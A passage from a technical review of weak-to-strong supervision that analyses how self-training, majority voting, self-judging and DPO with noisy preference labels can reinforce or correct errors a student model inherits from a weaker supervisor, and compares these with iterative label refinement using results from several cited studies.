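The preference pairs would look fairly good on average. If the rejected answer is a random minority sample, it is correct on about 17 of the 25 questions with an inherited error and on none of the 60 where the chosen answer is correct. Chosen answers are then right 71 per cent of the time and rejected ones 20 per cent, a difference of 51 points. Prasad and colleagues measured a difference of 57 points at their best threshold on MATH, so pairs of roughly this quality can improve a student's score while reinforcing a sizeable group of errors.

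A stricter threshold would not help here, because the student is exactly as confident in its inherited errors as in its right answers. The assumption of exact confidence also makes little difference. With ten samples and a minimum of six votes, about 51 of the 60 questions, 21 of the 25, and at most one or two of the other 15 would pass, so the share of right labels would stay close to 70 per cent.

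The 25 errors could still be corrected if what the student learns on other questions carries over to them, or if information comes in from outside. Carry-over would have to raise the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by a factor of more than 3.5 (0.7 divided by 0.2), while training on the question's own preference pair lowers those odds. A partly learned error is much easier to correct. If the student gave the wrong answer 50 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent, the question would fall below the threshold and produce no pair, and the odds would only have to rise by a factor of more than 1.25.

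Four conditions therefore matter:

| Condition | Correction is more likely when | Reinforcement is more likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of errors | Wrong answers scatter | The student repeats the same mistake |
| Most frequent answer | It is already right | It is the supervisor's mistake |
| Judging | The student recognises right answers more reliably than it writes them | Its judgement contains the same error as its answers |
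| Prompts | They are new to the student | The student has already learned weak labels for them |

### Training towards the most likely answer

The second condition follows from the mathematics of training a model on a reward it produces itself. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that a model can't create new information by training on its own output, so any gain must come from making better use of what the model already contains. Finding a model's most likely response can be extremely hard, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. A model can therefore improve through what the paper calls sharpening, in which it samples many responses, scores them and trains on the best, so that it later produces such responses without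 the search.

Suppose the reward is the response's log-probability under the starting model $\pi_0$. The exact solution to the RLHF problem then becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If each final answer counts as a single outcome, an inherited error with probabilities of 0.7 for the wrong answer, 0.2 for the right one and 0.1 for a third becomes 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. A smaller $\beta$ makes the result more extreme but never changes the order. The same holds for a vote. If the reward is the share $P(a)$ of samples that end in answer $a$, the solution is

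$$P^*(a) \propto P(a)\,\exp\big(P(a)/\beta\big)$$

and the answer that was most common before is still the most common afterwards. DPO on majority labels is not identical to either formula, but on each question taken alone it pushes in the same direction.

The paper's guarantees depend on how much probability the starting model gives its top-ranked response $y^*(x)$. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, which is the average of $1/\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)$ over all prompts. The guarantee for a DPO-style method also requires the top-ranked response to lead the second-ranked one by some margin. In the example, the inherited errors satisfy both conditions as well as the right answers do. These conditions don't require the top-ranked response to be correct, and neither do the guarantees over many rounds in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, which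 concern the model's internal consistency.

Sharpening can nevertheless raise a test score, even one measured with greedy decoding. Suppose a student starts its solution with "Let" with probability 0.6 and with "First" with probability 0.4. After "Let" there are three equally likely continuations, so each full solution has a probability of 0.2. After "First" there is only one, so that solution has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks "Let" and misses the most likely solution. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* proves that greedy decoding always finds the most likely response if its probability is above one half. Training that concentrates probability on the most likely solution can therefore fix such cases, and this improves accuracy when that solution is correct.

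The paper tested how often a model's most probable response is correct by drawing 50 responses per question from models such as Phi-3.5-Mini and Mistral 7B and keeping the most probable one. For every model, this beat greedy decoding on at least one dataset, and correct responses generally had higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Majority voting usually gave larger gains. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, either because the model was too poor at the task for its probabilities to be a useful guide or because the most probable responses were too short to include the necessary reasoning.

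Fine-tuning on the selected responses kept some of the benefit. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, accuracy rose by 19 per cent for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, 12 per cent on ProntoQA (a set of logical reasoning questions) and 2 per cent on GSM8K, and by 9 per cent, with a wide margin of error, for Mistral 7B on MATH. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run and cover only combinations of model and task that had looked promising beforehand. The experiment also didn't include models that had just learned a weak supervisor's mistakes. Learning those mistakes would weaken the link between probability and correctness that the method relies on.

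Yang and colleagues' self-written pairs, which left their student's greedy score almost unchanged, fit this account.

### When the student judges better than it writes

A judge can do what a vote can't, because its verdict on an answer needn't follow the answer's frequency. In the example, suppose the student checks each sample and trains only on those it accepts. If it accepts right answers with probability $t$ and the inherited wrong answer with probability $f$, the right answer becomes the most common accepted one when

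$$0.2\,t > 0.7\,f, \qquad \text{or} \qquad t/f > 3.5$$

The table shows three possible judges. The third is as good as the second on most answers, but on the 25 questions with an error inherited from the supervisor, it accepts the error more readily than the right answer.

| Judge | Right answers among accepted samples on the 25 questions | Expected correct answers out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| No judging | 20% | 47 |
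| Accepts 90% of right and 20% of wrong answers | 53% | 68 |
| Accepts 80% of right and 40% of wrong answers | 33% | 58 |
| Like the second, but accepts 60% of right answers and 90% of inherited errors on the 25 questions | 15% | 53 |

Only the first judge reverses the inherited errors. The second makes the right answers more common on those questions, whereas a majority vote would eliminate the right answers. The third reinforces the inherited errors, even though overall accuracy still rises by 6 questions.

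The rise in the last column is the generation-verification gap from *Mind the Gap*. The gap is an average, so it can be positive even when the model's checks do harm on some group of questions. It is best measured separately on questions the supervisor got wrong, which requires correct answers for at least a test set.

*Mind the Gap* measured this gap by drawing 128 answers to each question and having the same model check each one. On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B and two Qwen models with half a billion parameters showed no positive gap with nearly all checking methods, even though they could solve some of the problems. With some methods, such as writing out reasoning before giving a score, the gap relative to the room for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. That is encouraging for strong students, and current models are much more capable than those in the study, which came from the Qwen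 1.5 to 2.5, Llama 2 to 3.1 and Yi 1.5 families.

How much a model gains from checking its own answers depends on the task as well as the model. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen2 72B answered 41.45 per cent correctly, and selecting answers by its own checks raised this by at most 0.28 points. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check an answer against. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model solved only 8.82 per cent, but self-checking added 16.99 points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing on these puzzles, although checking a completed Sudoku seems much easier than solving one.

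Self-checking is unlikely to remove a false fact that a student has inherited from its supervisor. It is more likely to fix a skipped step in a maths problem, since the student can work through the problem again and notice the discrepancy. But no model in *Mind the Gap* had first trained on a weaker model's mistakes, so the paper's gaps may overstate the gap that remains after weak supervision. Using the weak supervisor as the judge isn't reliable either. When one model checked another's answers, the gap shrank with a more capable writer and grew with a more capable checker, and it wasn't always positive when the checker was the smaller model.

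Models trained repeatedly on such checks also lost rare right answers, as in the example. With Qwen 1.5 models on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to produce at least one right answer in a few samples, but less likely to produce one in many samples. The paper suggests that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. It also found that the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved more in the first round than their checks could explain, because they had learned to put the answer in the required format. A rise in accuracy after one round is therefore weak evidence that the student has corrected any errors.

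### Which questions the lesson comes from

How training on one question affects another depends on how similar the two are. Suppose all 25 inherited errors involve the word "twice" and the student gets only five other "twice" questions right. Most of the relevant pairs then reward ignoring the word, so the round will probably make the mistake more common on new questions too. If the 25 errors are of many different kinds, each may have plenty of similar questions on which the student prefers the right answer, and the pairs from those questions could outweigh the erroneous ones. This is the neighbour condition from Lang and colleagues' theory, with the student's majority answers in place of the supervisor's labels. A systematic error therefore does damage both by becoming the majority answer on its own questions and by spreading to similar ones.

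The choice of prompts matters because a student follows its supervisor most closely on the questions it trained on. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students with 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of the classification tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. They also trained a copy of each student on correct labels and sorted the test questions by whether the copy was right and whether the supervisor was right.

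Where the supervisor was wrong and the copy was right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9 per cent of the time, evidently by drawing on its own knowledge. On the other 28.1 per cent, the student was wrong even though the same model could have learned the right answer, so a second stage could improve results most there. Where the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2 per cent of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that only the supervisor had. Some of it could also be chance, because two training runs of the same model never make exactly the same mistakes. On a yes-or-no question that the copy gets wrong, a student that disagrees with the copy is right whatever the reason for the disagreement.

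They also found that the student reverted to its earlier beliefs more often on new questions than on its training questions. This favours using new prompts in the second stage. If the student has partly memorised the supervisor's wrong answer to a question, its samples will probably agree on that answer. On a similar new question, the same error may appear in too few samples to win the vote or reach the threshold. New prompts are also easy to collect because a vote doesn't need correct answers, but they don't help with an error the student has learned as a general rule.

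Falling back discards some of the supervisor's mistakes, but also some correct information that only the supervisor had.

### A second student trained on the first one's labels

The closest test of reusing the same prompts comes from Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*. They used eight datasets, including GSM8K, SciQ and tests of common sense and logic. They trained Qwen 1.5 models of 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, with each smaller model supervising the next size up. After training the student on the weak labels, they had it answer the same training questions and sorted the results into five groups: both models right, only the student right, only the supervisor right, both wrong with the same answer, and both wrong with different answers.

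The student and its supervisor gave the same answer on most questions, right or wrong. Where they differed, the student was right more often, so its labels were more accurate than the ones it had learned from. Zhou, Shen and Cheng then trained a second student on the first one's labels. It did worse than the first student, which was right more often when the two disagreed. The second student also scored below a student trained on the original weak labels, even though the labels it learned from contained fewer mistakes. Training on both sets of labels gave a result in between.

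They conclude that the first student is overconfident and that its labels are less varied than the supervisor's. Li and Cai's linear theory, in which a student drops only the errors it can't represent, suggests another reason for the lack of improvement. After the first student relabels the data, a second student of the same design can reproduce all the errors that remain. The theory therefore predicts no change, though imperfect copying in real training could make the second student slightly worse. The supervisor's labels contain more mistakes, but a student can't easily learn some of them.

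This experiment used relabelling and SFT, not DPO. It had no rejected answers, and no vote or confidence threshold filtered the second student's training data. In the worked example, this kind of relabelling would also include the 15 questions on which the student has no clear favourite, and most of those labels would probably be wrong. The result is therefore good evidence that more accurate labels don't guarantee a better student when the student made them itself. It is much weaker evidence about preference training, where filtering and a contrast between two answers could change the outcome.

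Their own method returned to the weak labels and used a classifier to select some for further training. They trained the classifier to accept answers on which student and supervisor agreed and to reject the student's answers where they differed. The selected labels were more accurate than either model's full set and kept a larger share of the cases in which only the supervisor was right. Training on them helped the student more than training on its own labels. With the smallest supervisor, PGR rose from about 30 to about 50 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter student gained little, since it already performed well.

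### Help from another model

Bringing in outside information often means using another model, which helps most when that model makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues measure this with an index that compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

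Two models that are each right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions would agree 68 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full index uses the models' probabilities instead of only their final choices, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

The less similar a supervisor was to its untrained student, the more the student gained from weak labels (correlation −0.85). Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, because a supervisor that is much more accurate than the untrained student is both less similar to it and more useful. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant. These correlations don't prove that dissimilarity causes the gain, because nobody has yet found a way to make a model less similar to another without also changing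 its abilities.

Models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent expected by chance. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions with up to ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often, so a Llama supervisor and a Llama student probably share some mistakes before the first stage begins.

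This makes agreement between models weaker evidence that a label is correct than it appears. If Gemma 2B and Llama 2 70B had given the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong on GSM8K, only about 41 per cent of the labels that passed the first-stage agreement filter would have been correct. The filter did far better because wrong answers to a maths problem can be almost any number, so two models are unlikely to give the same one. It would be much less reliable on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong answers.

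A separate judge has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as an answer key overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues report that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge, working without the correct answers, rated the 7-billion-parameter Qwen as 71 per cent correct and Llama 3.1 70B as 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen scored 41 per cent and the Llama 51. If such a judge ranked a student's samples, it would put errors it shared with the student among the chosen answers.

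Both studies also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Kim and colleagues saw this even after accounting for developer and architecture. A stronger supervisor gives better labels, but it may also differ less from the student in the ways that make supervision informative. Training the student on the supervisor's labels probably makes the two even more similar. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides a measure that could track this. Each model answers every question five times, and the measure is based on how many of the 25 pairings, with one answer from each model, contain the same wrong answer twice. Comparing student and supervisor this way before and after a round of DPO would show whether the round had removed inherited errors or only made the student more consistent. The measure requires correct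 answers, as does the generation-verification gap.

Even when models know different things, it is hard to combine their knowledge without correct labels. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the untrained students averaged 75.1 per cent, the supervisors 79.2 and the weakly trained students 82.5. Training on correct labels gave 86.3. They put the ceiling at 89.2 per cent for a student that could also use everything its supervisor knew, but reaching it would require knowing which model to believe on each question. A vote among many models doesn't reliably identify which ones are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, below the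 best single model's 90.5 per cent.

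## How hard to train on unreliable preferences, and the alternative of repairing the data

Every ranking signal orders some pairs wrongly, and nobody can identify those pairs without the true answers. A developer can still control how far the student moves in response to its labels, which in DPO depends mainly on β. A small β lets a few labels change the student a great deal, while a large β keeps the student near its reference model, so it retains most of its inherited errors.

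### What wrong labels do to the reward margin

Suppose answer $a$ is clearly better than answer $b$, but the ranking signal puts $b$ first with probability $\varepsilon$. Let $m$ be the implicit reward of $a$ minus that of $b$. The average DPO loss on this pair is

$$L(m) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(m) - (1-\varepsilon)$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$, which gives

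$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The student's confidence in the order of a pair ends up equal to the probability that the label is correct. The best margin is 1.39 at an error rate of 0.2, 0.41 at 0.4 and zero at 0.5. Above 0.5 it turns negative, and the student learns to prefer the worse answer. Error rates of 0.2 to 0.4 are realistic. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise in that share of preference labels, from both human and model annotators.

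The margin is β times a difference between two log ratios, so dividing it by β shows how far the probabilities move. Training multiplies the odds of $a$ against $b$ by

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

| Error rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 1,000,000 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 58 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.017 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

β changes the size of the shift but not its direction. With β at 0.1, even labels that are wrong 40 per cent of the time push the student a long way towards the better answer, and labels that are wrong 60 per cent of the time push it just as far towards the worse one.

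The formula assumes that the student sees many labels for the same pair, or can't tell the correctly labelled pairs from the others. Most datasets have one label per pair, and a large model may be able to fit each label separately. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β, so only the learning rate and the length of training limit the margin. Real training also stops well before the best margin, so Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyses a limited number of training steps instead of the end point.

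A biased judge can reverse the margin even if most of its labels are right. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a more general formula for cases where the true preference isn't clear-cut. If a share $\eta$ of readers prefer $a$, the judge flips their preference with probability $\varepsilon_0$, and it flips the opposite preference with probability $\varepsilon_1$, then the share of labels that favour $a$ is

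$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,\eta + \varepsilon_1(1-\eta)$$

Suppose 60 per cent of readers prefer the shorter of two answers. A judge biased towards length flips 40 per cent of those preferences, but only 10 per cent of the preferences for the longer answer. Only 40 per cent of the labels then favour the shorter answer ($q = 0.40$), so the student learns to prefer the longer one, even though 72 per cent of the labels match what the readers wanted.

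### Why an average error rate misleads

Suppose the labels on 100 questions are wrong 20 per cent of the time on average, and β is 0.5. If every question has the same error rate, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 16 on all of them. But the average is also 20 per cent if the labels are wrong 5 per cent of the time on 80 questions and 80 per cent of the time on the other 20. Training then multiplies the odds by 361 on the 80 questions and divides them by 16 on the 20. A developer who knew only the average could not tell which of these would happen.

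Majority voting concentrates errors even more. The vote picks one final answer per question, so if that answer is wrong, the chosen answer is wrong in every pair from that question. In the earlier example of 100 questions, 29 per cent of the labels that passed the threshold were wrong, all on questions with an inherited error. A larger β would have slowed the damage on those 25 questions, but also the improvement on the other 60.

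*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested errors that follow a pattern by training Pythia 2.8B on human preferences with labels flipped according to length, so that shorter answers tended to win. Once the flip rate reached 20 per cent, Dr.DPO, a loss designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. This suggests that a method that assumes random errors can be worse than no protection when the errors follow a pattern.

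### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Conservative DPO assumes an error rate in advance and trains partly on the reversed pair. Writing $L(y_w, y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss, it minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)$$

Even a pair with a single label now has a finite best margin, $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which protects against overfitting by keeping the student from becoming ever more certain of that label. But if the labels really are wrong at rate $\varepsilon$, the errors already reduce the margin, and the method reduces it again. At an error rate of 0.4, the better answer gets $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ of the total weight, and the best margin is only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for plain DPO. Some methods vary the assumed error rate from pair to pair, for example by how well the rankings from successive rounds agree.

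Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for random errors instead. Their loss subtracts the reversed pair:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, the robust DPO loss equals the DPO loss on correct labels. It needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as training on clean labels, or about 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. The loss also pushes harder on every pair, including those with wrong labels. Plain DPO weights each pair's gradient by a number between 0 and 1, and robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to that weight, which is 2 at an error rate of 0.4. The method relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among any pairs from which the student learns a common lesson.

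Robust DPO can work very well when the label errors are random. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and flipped 40 per cent of the preference labels. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO scored 0.99 on a sentiment classifier, the same as plain DPO with clean labels. With the noisy labels, plain DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. However, robust DPO was given the true flip rate, which a developer would have to estimate.

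Conservative DPO also did badly in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), with a win rate 9 to 10 points below plain DPO's on a planning dataset with 10 to 30 per cent of labels flipped. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that plain DPO beat robust methods without noise, and that the stronger setting of its own method helped only at the highest noise level tested. A cautious loss can therefore make results worse, so it isn't a safe default.

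*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training whether each pair's label is correct, reversed or a tie. In principle, this suits concentrated errors better because the correction can differ between pairs. But if such an estimate relied on the student's own beliefs, an inherited error would look like a correct label.

An added SFT term may have helped ORPO do better than DPO on Yang and colleagues' MATH pairs, but it trains the student to imitate the chosen answer even when that answer is wrong. It keeps doing so after the margin has become large and the DPO term's gradient is close to zero.

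### Weighting pairs by confidence

Another option is to give more weight to the labels most likely to be right. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a weak model gives each answer a score $s$, and the answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one. The method multiplies the DPO loss for the pair by

$$C = 2\,\sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big) - 1$$

Equal scores give a weight of zero, a difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. If the weak model's confidence is accurate, the weight equals $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that this label is wrong.

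The weight doesn't change the best margin for a pair taken alone, because it scales that pair's whole loss. It matters when the student can't distinguish several pairs and so gives them all the same margin. Suppose there are 100 such pairs, and the label error rate is 0.1 for 50 of them and 0.4 for the other 50. Without weights, the combined error rate is 0.25 and the best margin is 1.10. Weights of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second lower the effective error rate to 0.16 and raise the best margin to 1.66.

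The weak models were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on 30 per cent of the human labels in each dataset. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, they agreed with the human labels on only about 64 per cent of pairs. The main measure was how often a separate reward model scored the trained student's answer above its answer after SFT alone, so 50 per cent means no improvement. The table averages results on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data and the two combined.

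| Labels used for DPO | OPT-1.3B student | Qwen2.5-7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Weak model, all pairs | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Weak model, most confident 30% | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| Weak model, all pairs weighted by confidence | 71.8 | 72.7 |

The gain from keeping only the confident labels is good evidence that the weak model's confidence is informative about which labels are worth learning. The exact figures are less dependable, because they come from single runs and the paper gives both 64.4 and 71.5 per cent for what appears to be the same OPT student trained on human labels from the combined data. The method's advantage also shrank for larger students. With Qwen2.5-14B on the combined data, weighting scored 80.6 per cent, slightly below the 81.4 per cent of an older method that uses weak labels without weights.

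Confidence offers less protection against errors the weak model has learned thoroughly. When harmful answers were deliberately labelled as preferred in the weak model's training data, raising the share of these false labels from 5 to 20 per cent lowered the student's harmlessness score from 69.3 to 65.1. The older method's score fell further, from 70.1 to 62.2.

These pairs came from existing datasets, but in a further test Qwen2.5-3B wrote both answers during training, as in the loop, and the weak model ranked and weighted them. The student scored 55.1 per cent on HH-RLHF and 46.2 per cent on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. On the summaries, the reward model used for evaluation rated the answers from before DPO higher more often than those from after it. With a dedicated reward model of about the same size in place of the weak judge, the student scored 85.3 and 66.9 per cent,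 so a small judge can do this job. The paper attributes the lower scores to the student's own answers differing too much from the ones the weak model had learned to compare.

### A weak judge ranking the student's own answers

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, used weak supervision in both stages. They trained a small model on correct answers to half of the training questions, had it answer the other half, and trained the student on those answers through SFT. They also trained a copy of the small model as a judge, using pairs that each contained a correct answer and a poorer one. They sampled the poorer answers from the answer-writing model at ten points during its training.

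The student then wrote six answers to each question. Ye and colleagues made three pairs from them, had the judge rank each pair, and ran DPO on the 15 per cent of rankings in which the judge was most confident. In one GSM8K test, the student scored 36 per cent after a round of DPO on the confident rankings and 32 per cent after a round on all the rankings.

In four tests, a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B on GSM8K and on SaferPaca, a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse. Gemma 2B also supervised Llama 3 70B on BIRD, which asks for database queries, and Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 70B on GSM8K. SFT always produced a student that beat its supervisor but did much worse than a student trained on correct answers. Several rounds of DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes lowered the score.

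To test how much of this was due to the judge, Ye and colleagues replaced it on GSM8K with an oracle that compared answers with the true solution. DPO then improved the same weakly trained student, so its own answers contained enough to learn from, and poor ranking had held it back. Better ranking might also have made Yang and colleagues' self-written pairs work, so the failure of those pairs need not mean that a student can't learn from its own text.

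The best value of β depended on the quality of the rankings. With the oracle, smaller values consistently gave better students. With the weak judge, or an equal mixture of judge and oracle, small values became harmful as the rankings got worse, and only a sufficiently large β improved the student. Ye and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which training keeps increasing the reward it optimises after the true score has begun to fall. A large β limits over-optimisation, but it also prevents the large changes that accompanied the biggest gains under the oracle.

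The formula for the odds shows that there may be no single β that corrects the student's error on one question and preserves its right answer on another. Suppose the student gives the supervisor's wrong answer with probability 0.7 and the right one with probability 0.2, and the judge misranks these answers 40 per cent of the time. DPO then makes the right answer more likely than the wrong one only if β is below about 0.32. A β of 0.3 is just low enough, and multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 3.9. On another question, the student gives the right answer twice as often as the wrong one, but the judge misranks the pair 60 per cent of the time. With the same β, training divides those odds by 3.9, so the student ends up giving the wrong answer almost twice as often as the right one.

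### Repairing the data

Ye and colleagues' alternative uses the weak judge to improve the SFT data. They call it iterative label refinement, and each round has six steps:

1. Divide the current set of questions and answers into two halves.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained strong model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it did not train on.
4. Where a proposed answer differs enough from the existing one, ask the judge which is better. On GSM8K this means a different final number, and on BIRD a different result when the query runs.
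5. Replace the existing answer if the judge prefers the proposal, changing at most 15 per cent of the dataset and starting with the most confident decisions.
6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the whole revised dataset.

The method uses two copies because a student follows its supervisor most closely on the questions it trained on, as Goel and colleagues also found. A single student trained on all the weak labels would often propose the supervisor's mistake. Splitting the data can't do much about a mistake the supervisor makes throughout the data, because both halves contain it. The existing answer and the proposal will then agree, so the question never goes to the judge.

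Restarting from the pretrained model avoids the conflict over β, because the student has no reference model to stay close to and can change as much as the new data warrants. A wrong decision by the judge also does less harm, since it adds only one bad answer to a dataset of thousands, whereas DPO makes its largest updates on the wrong labels that contradict what the student had right.

Refinement did better than DPO in all four tests, and on GSM8K it helped the 70-billion-parameter student more than the 7-billion one. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Mistral 7B on GSM8K with Gemma 2B as the supervisor. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one.

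| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.91 | 35.20 | 34.62 | 34.12 |
| IPO | 36.04 | 35.71 | 35.03 | 34.60 |
| Conservative DPO | 35.89 | 35.36 | 35.63 | 35.30 |
| Robust DPO | 35.68 | 34.87 | 33.86 | 33.91 |
| DPO with answers from two half-trained students | 36.24 | 35.61 | 34.57 | 33.43 |
| DPO with the student's answer against the weak label | 36.26 | 36.24 | 35.38 | 34.82 |
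| Label refinement | 36.47 | 37.38 | 38.51 | 37.88 |

After one round, the methods score within a point of each other. Label refinement then takes the lead, while every version of DPO ends below its first-round score. Conservative DPO declines the least, which fits its purpose of limiting overconfidence. Robust DPO does worse than plain DPO in every round. Ye and colleagues point out that their judge's errors are systematic, and a loss that pushes harder on every pair is poorly suited to such errors.

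The row that pairs the student's answer with the weak label resembles the mixed pairs that helped Yang and colleagues' student. Here, such pairs did slightly better than plain DPO, but the score still fell from round to round. Yang and colleagues ranked the answers by the student's vote, while Ye and colleagues used the weak judge. The students and their first-stage training also differed, so the comparison is only a hint that the supervisor's text needs a good ranker to be useful.

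Refinement needs the judge, even though the judge makes many mistakes. When Ye and colleagues replaced a fixed share of the labels in each round without any comparison, the student got worse on all the tasks. This is surprising, because an inaccurate judge can reduce the net gain. Suppose that among 1,000 weak answers, 200 are wrong where the proposal is right, and 100 are right where the proposal is wrong. A judge that chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time repairs 120 answers and spoils 40, a net gain of 80. Accepting all 300 proposals would give a net gain of 100.

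They suggest that the cause may be collapse, the loss of quality that can follow when a model trains on its own uncurated text. This agrees with Zhou, Shen and Cheng, whose second student did worse when trained on the first student's labels, although these were more accurate. A simpler possibility is that each copy's answers are less accurate than the full student's, and perhaps no better than the labels they replace, because each copy has seen only half the data. Measuring the dataset's accuracy during blind replacement would distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy rose while the student got worse, the problem would be the kind of text.

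The cap on how many answers can be replaced per round also matters. On GSM8K, a cap of 5 per cent was too slow to help much, while much larger caps made progress less stable. The method also takes more compute than its short description suggests, because each round fine-tunes the strong model three times, twice on half the data and once on all of it.

### Hurried people as judges

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison of the methods with people providing both the answers and the preference judgments. Online workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 general instructions, and the researchers trained Llama 3 70B on those answers. Workers then made 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each comparison.

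DPO improved the student this time. With a small β the score rose quickly and then levelled off, and with a large β it rose slowly. Label refinement improved it more, and kept doing so in the second round. In one case a worker had described a random forest as a forest that doesn't appear on maps, and another replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method.

The results looked most like the simulated tests in which the weak answers were unreliable but the rankings were correct, probably because even a hurried person can usually tell which of two answers to an everyday instruction is better. The study therefore supports repairing human-written data, but it provides little evidence about comparisons that people find difficult. There were also signs that repairs might run out. Workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20 per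 cent of questions in both rounds, but less often in the second.

### When the student is its own judge

The link between label errors and β doesn't depend on which model ranks the answers. When a student ranks its own, choosing β still involves a tradeoff between amplifying its wrong labels and leaving its inherited errors in place. This tradeoff may be worse than for Ye and colleagues' student, because the self-ranking student's ranking errors tend to fall on the questions it already answers wrongly. But it can also rank answers better than a weak model, as Prasad and colleagues' results with majority votes on GSM8K suggest, although their student hadn't learned from a weak supervisor.

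Label refinement needs more adaptation. Its judge compares the supervisor's answer with the student's, and a student ranking by log-probability would nearly always choose its own. This would be much like replacing labels without a comparison, which did harm. A majority vote with a threshold would be more selective, changing a label only where enough of the answers from a model trained on the other half of the data agreed with each other and disagreed with the supervisor. Shi and colleagues' filtered relabelling comes close to this.

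Ye and colleagues did not let the student rank its own answers, so their results do not show whether a vote would have made DPO work in the same tests. One could find out by ranking the same sampled answers by vote, by weak judge and by oracle, then using each set of rankings separately for DPO and refinement. They also leave for later work whether their findings apply to RLHF with a separate reward model, and whether DPO becomes more useful after a few rounds of refinement, when the student has fewer of the supervisor's errors to unlearn.

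## Running several rounds: gains, decline and when to stop

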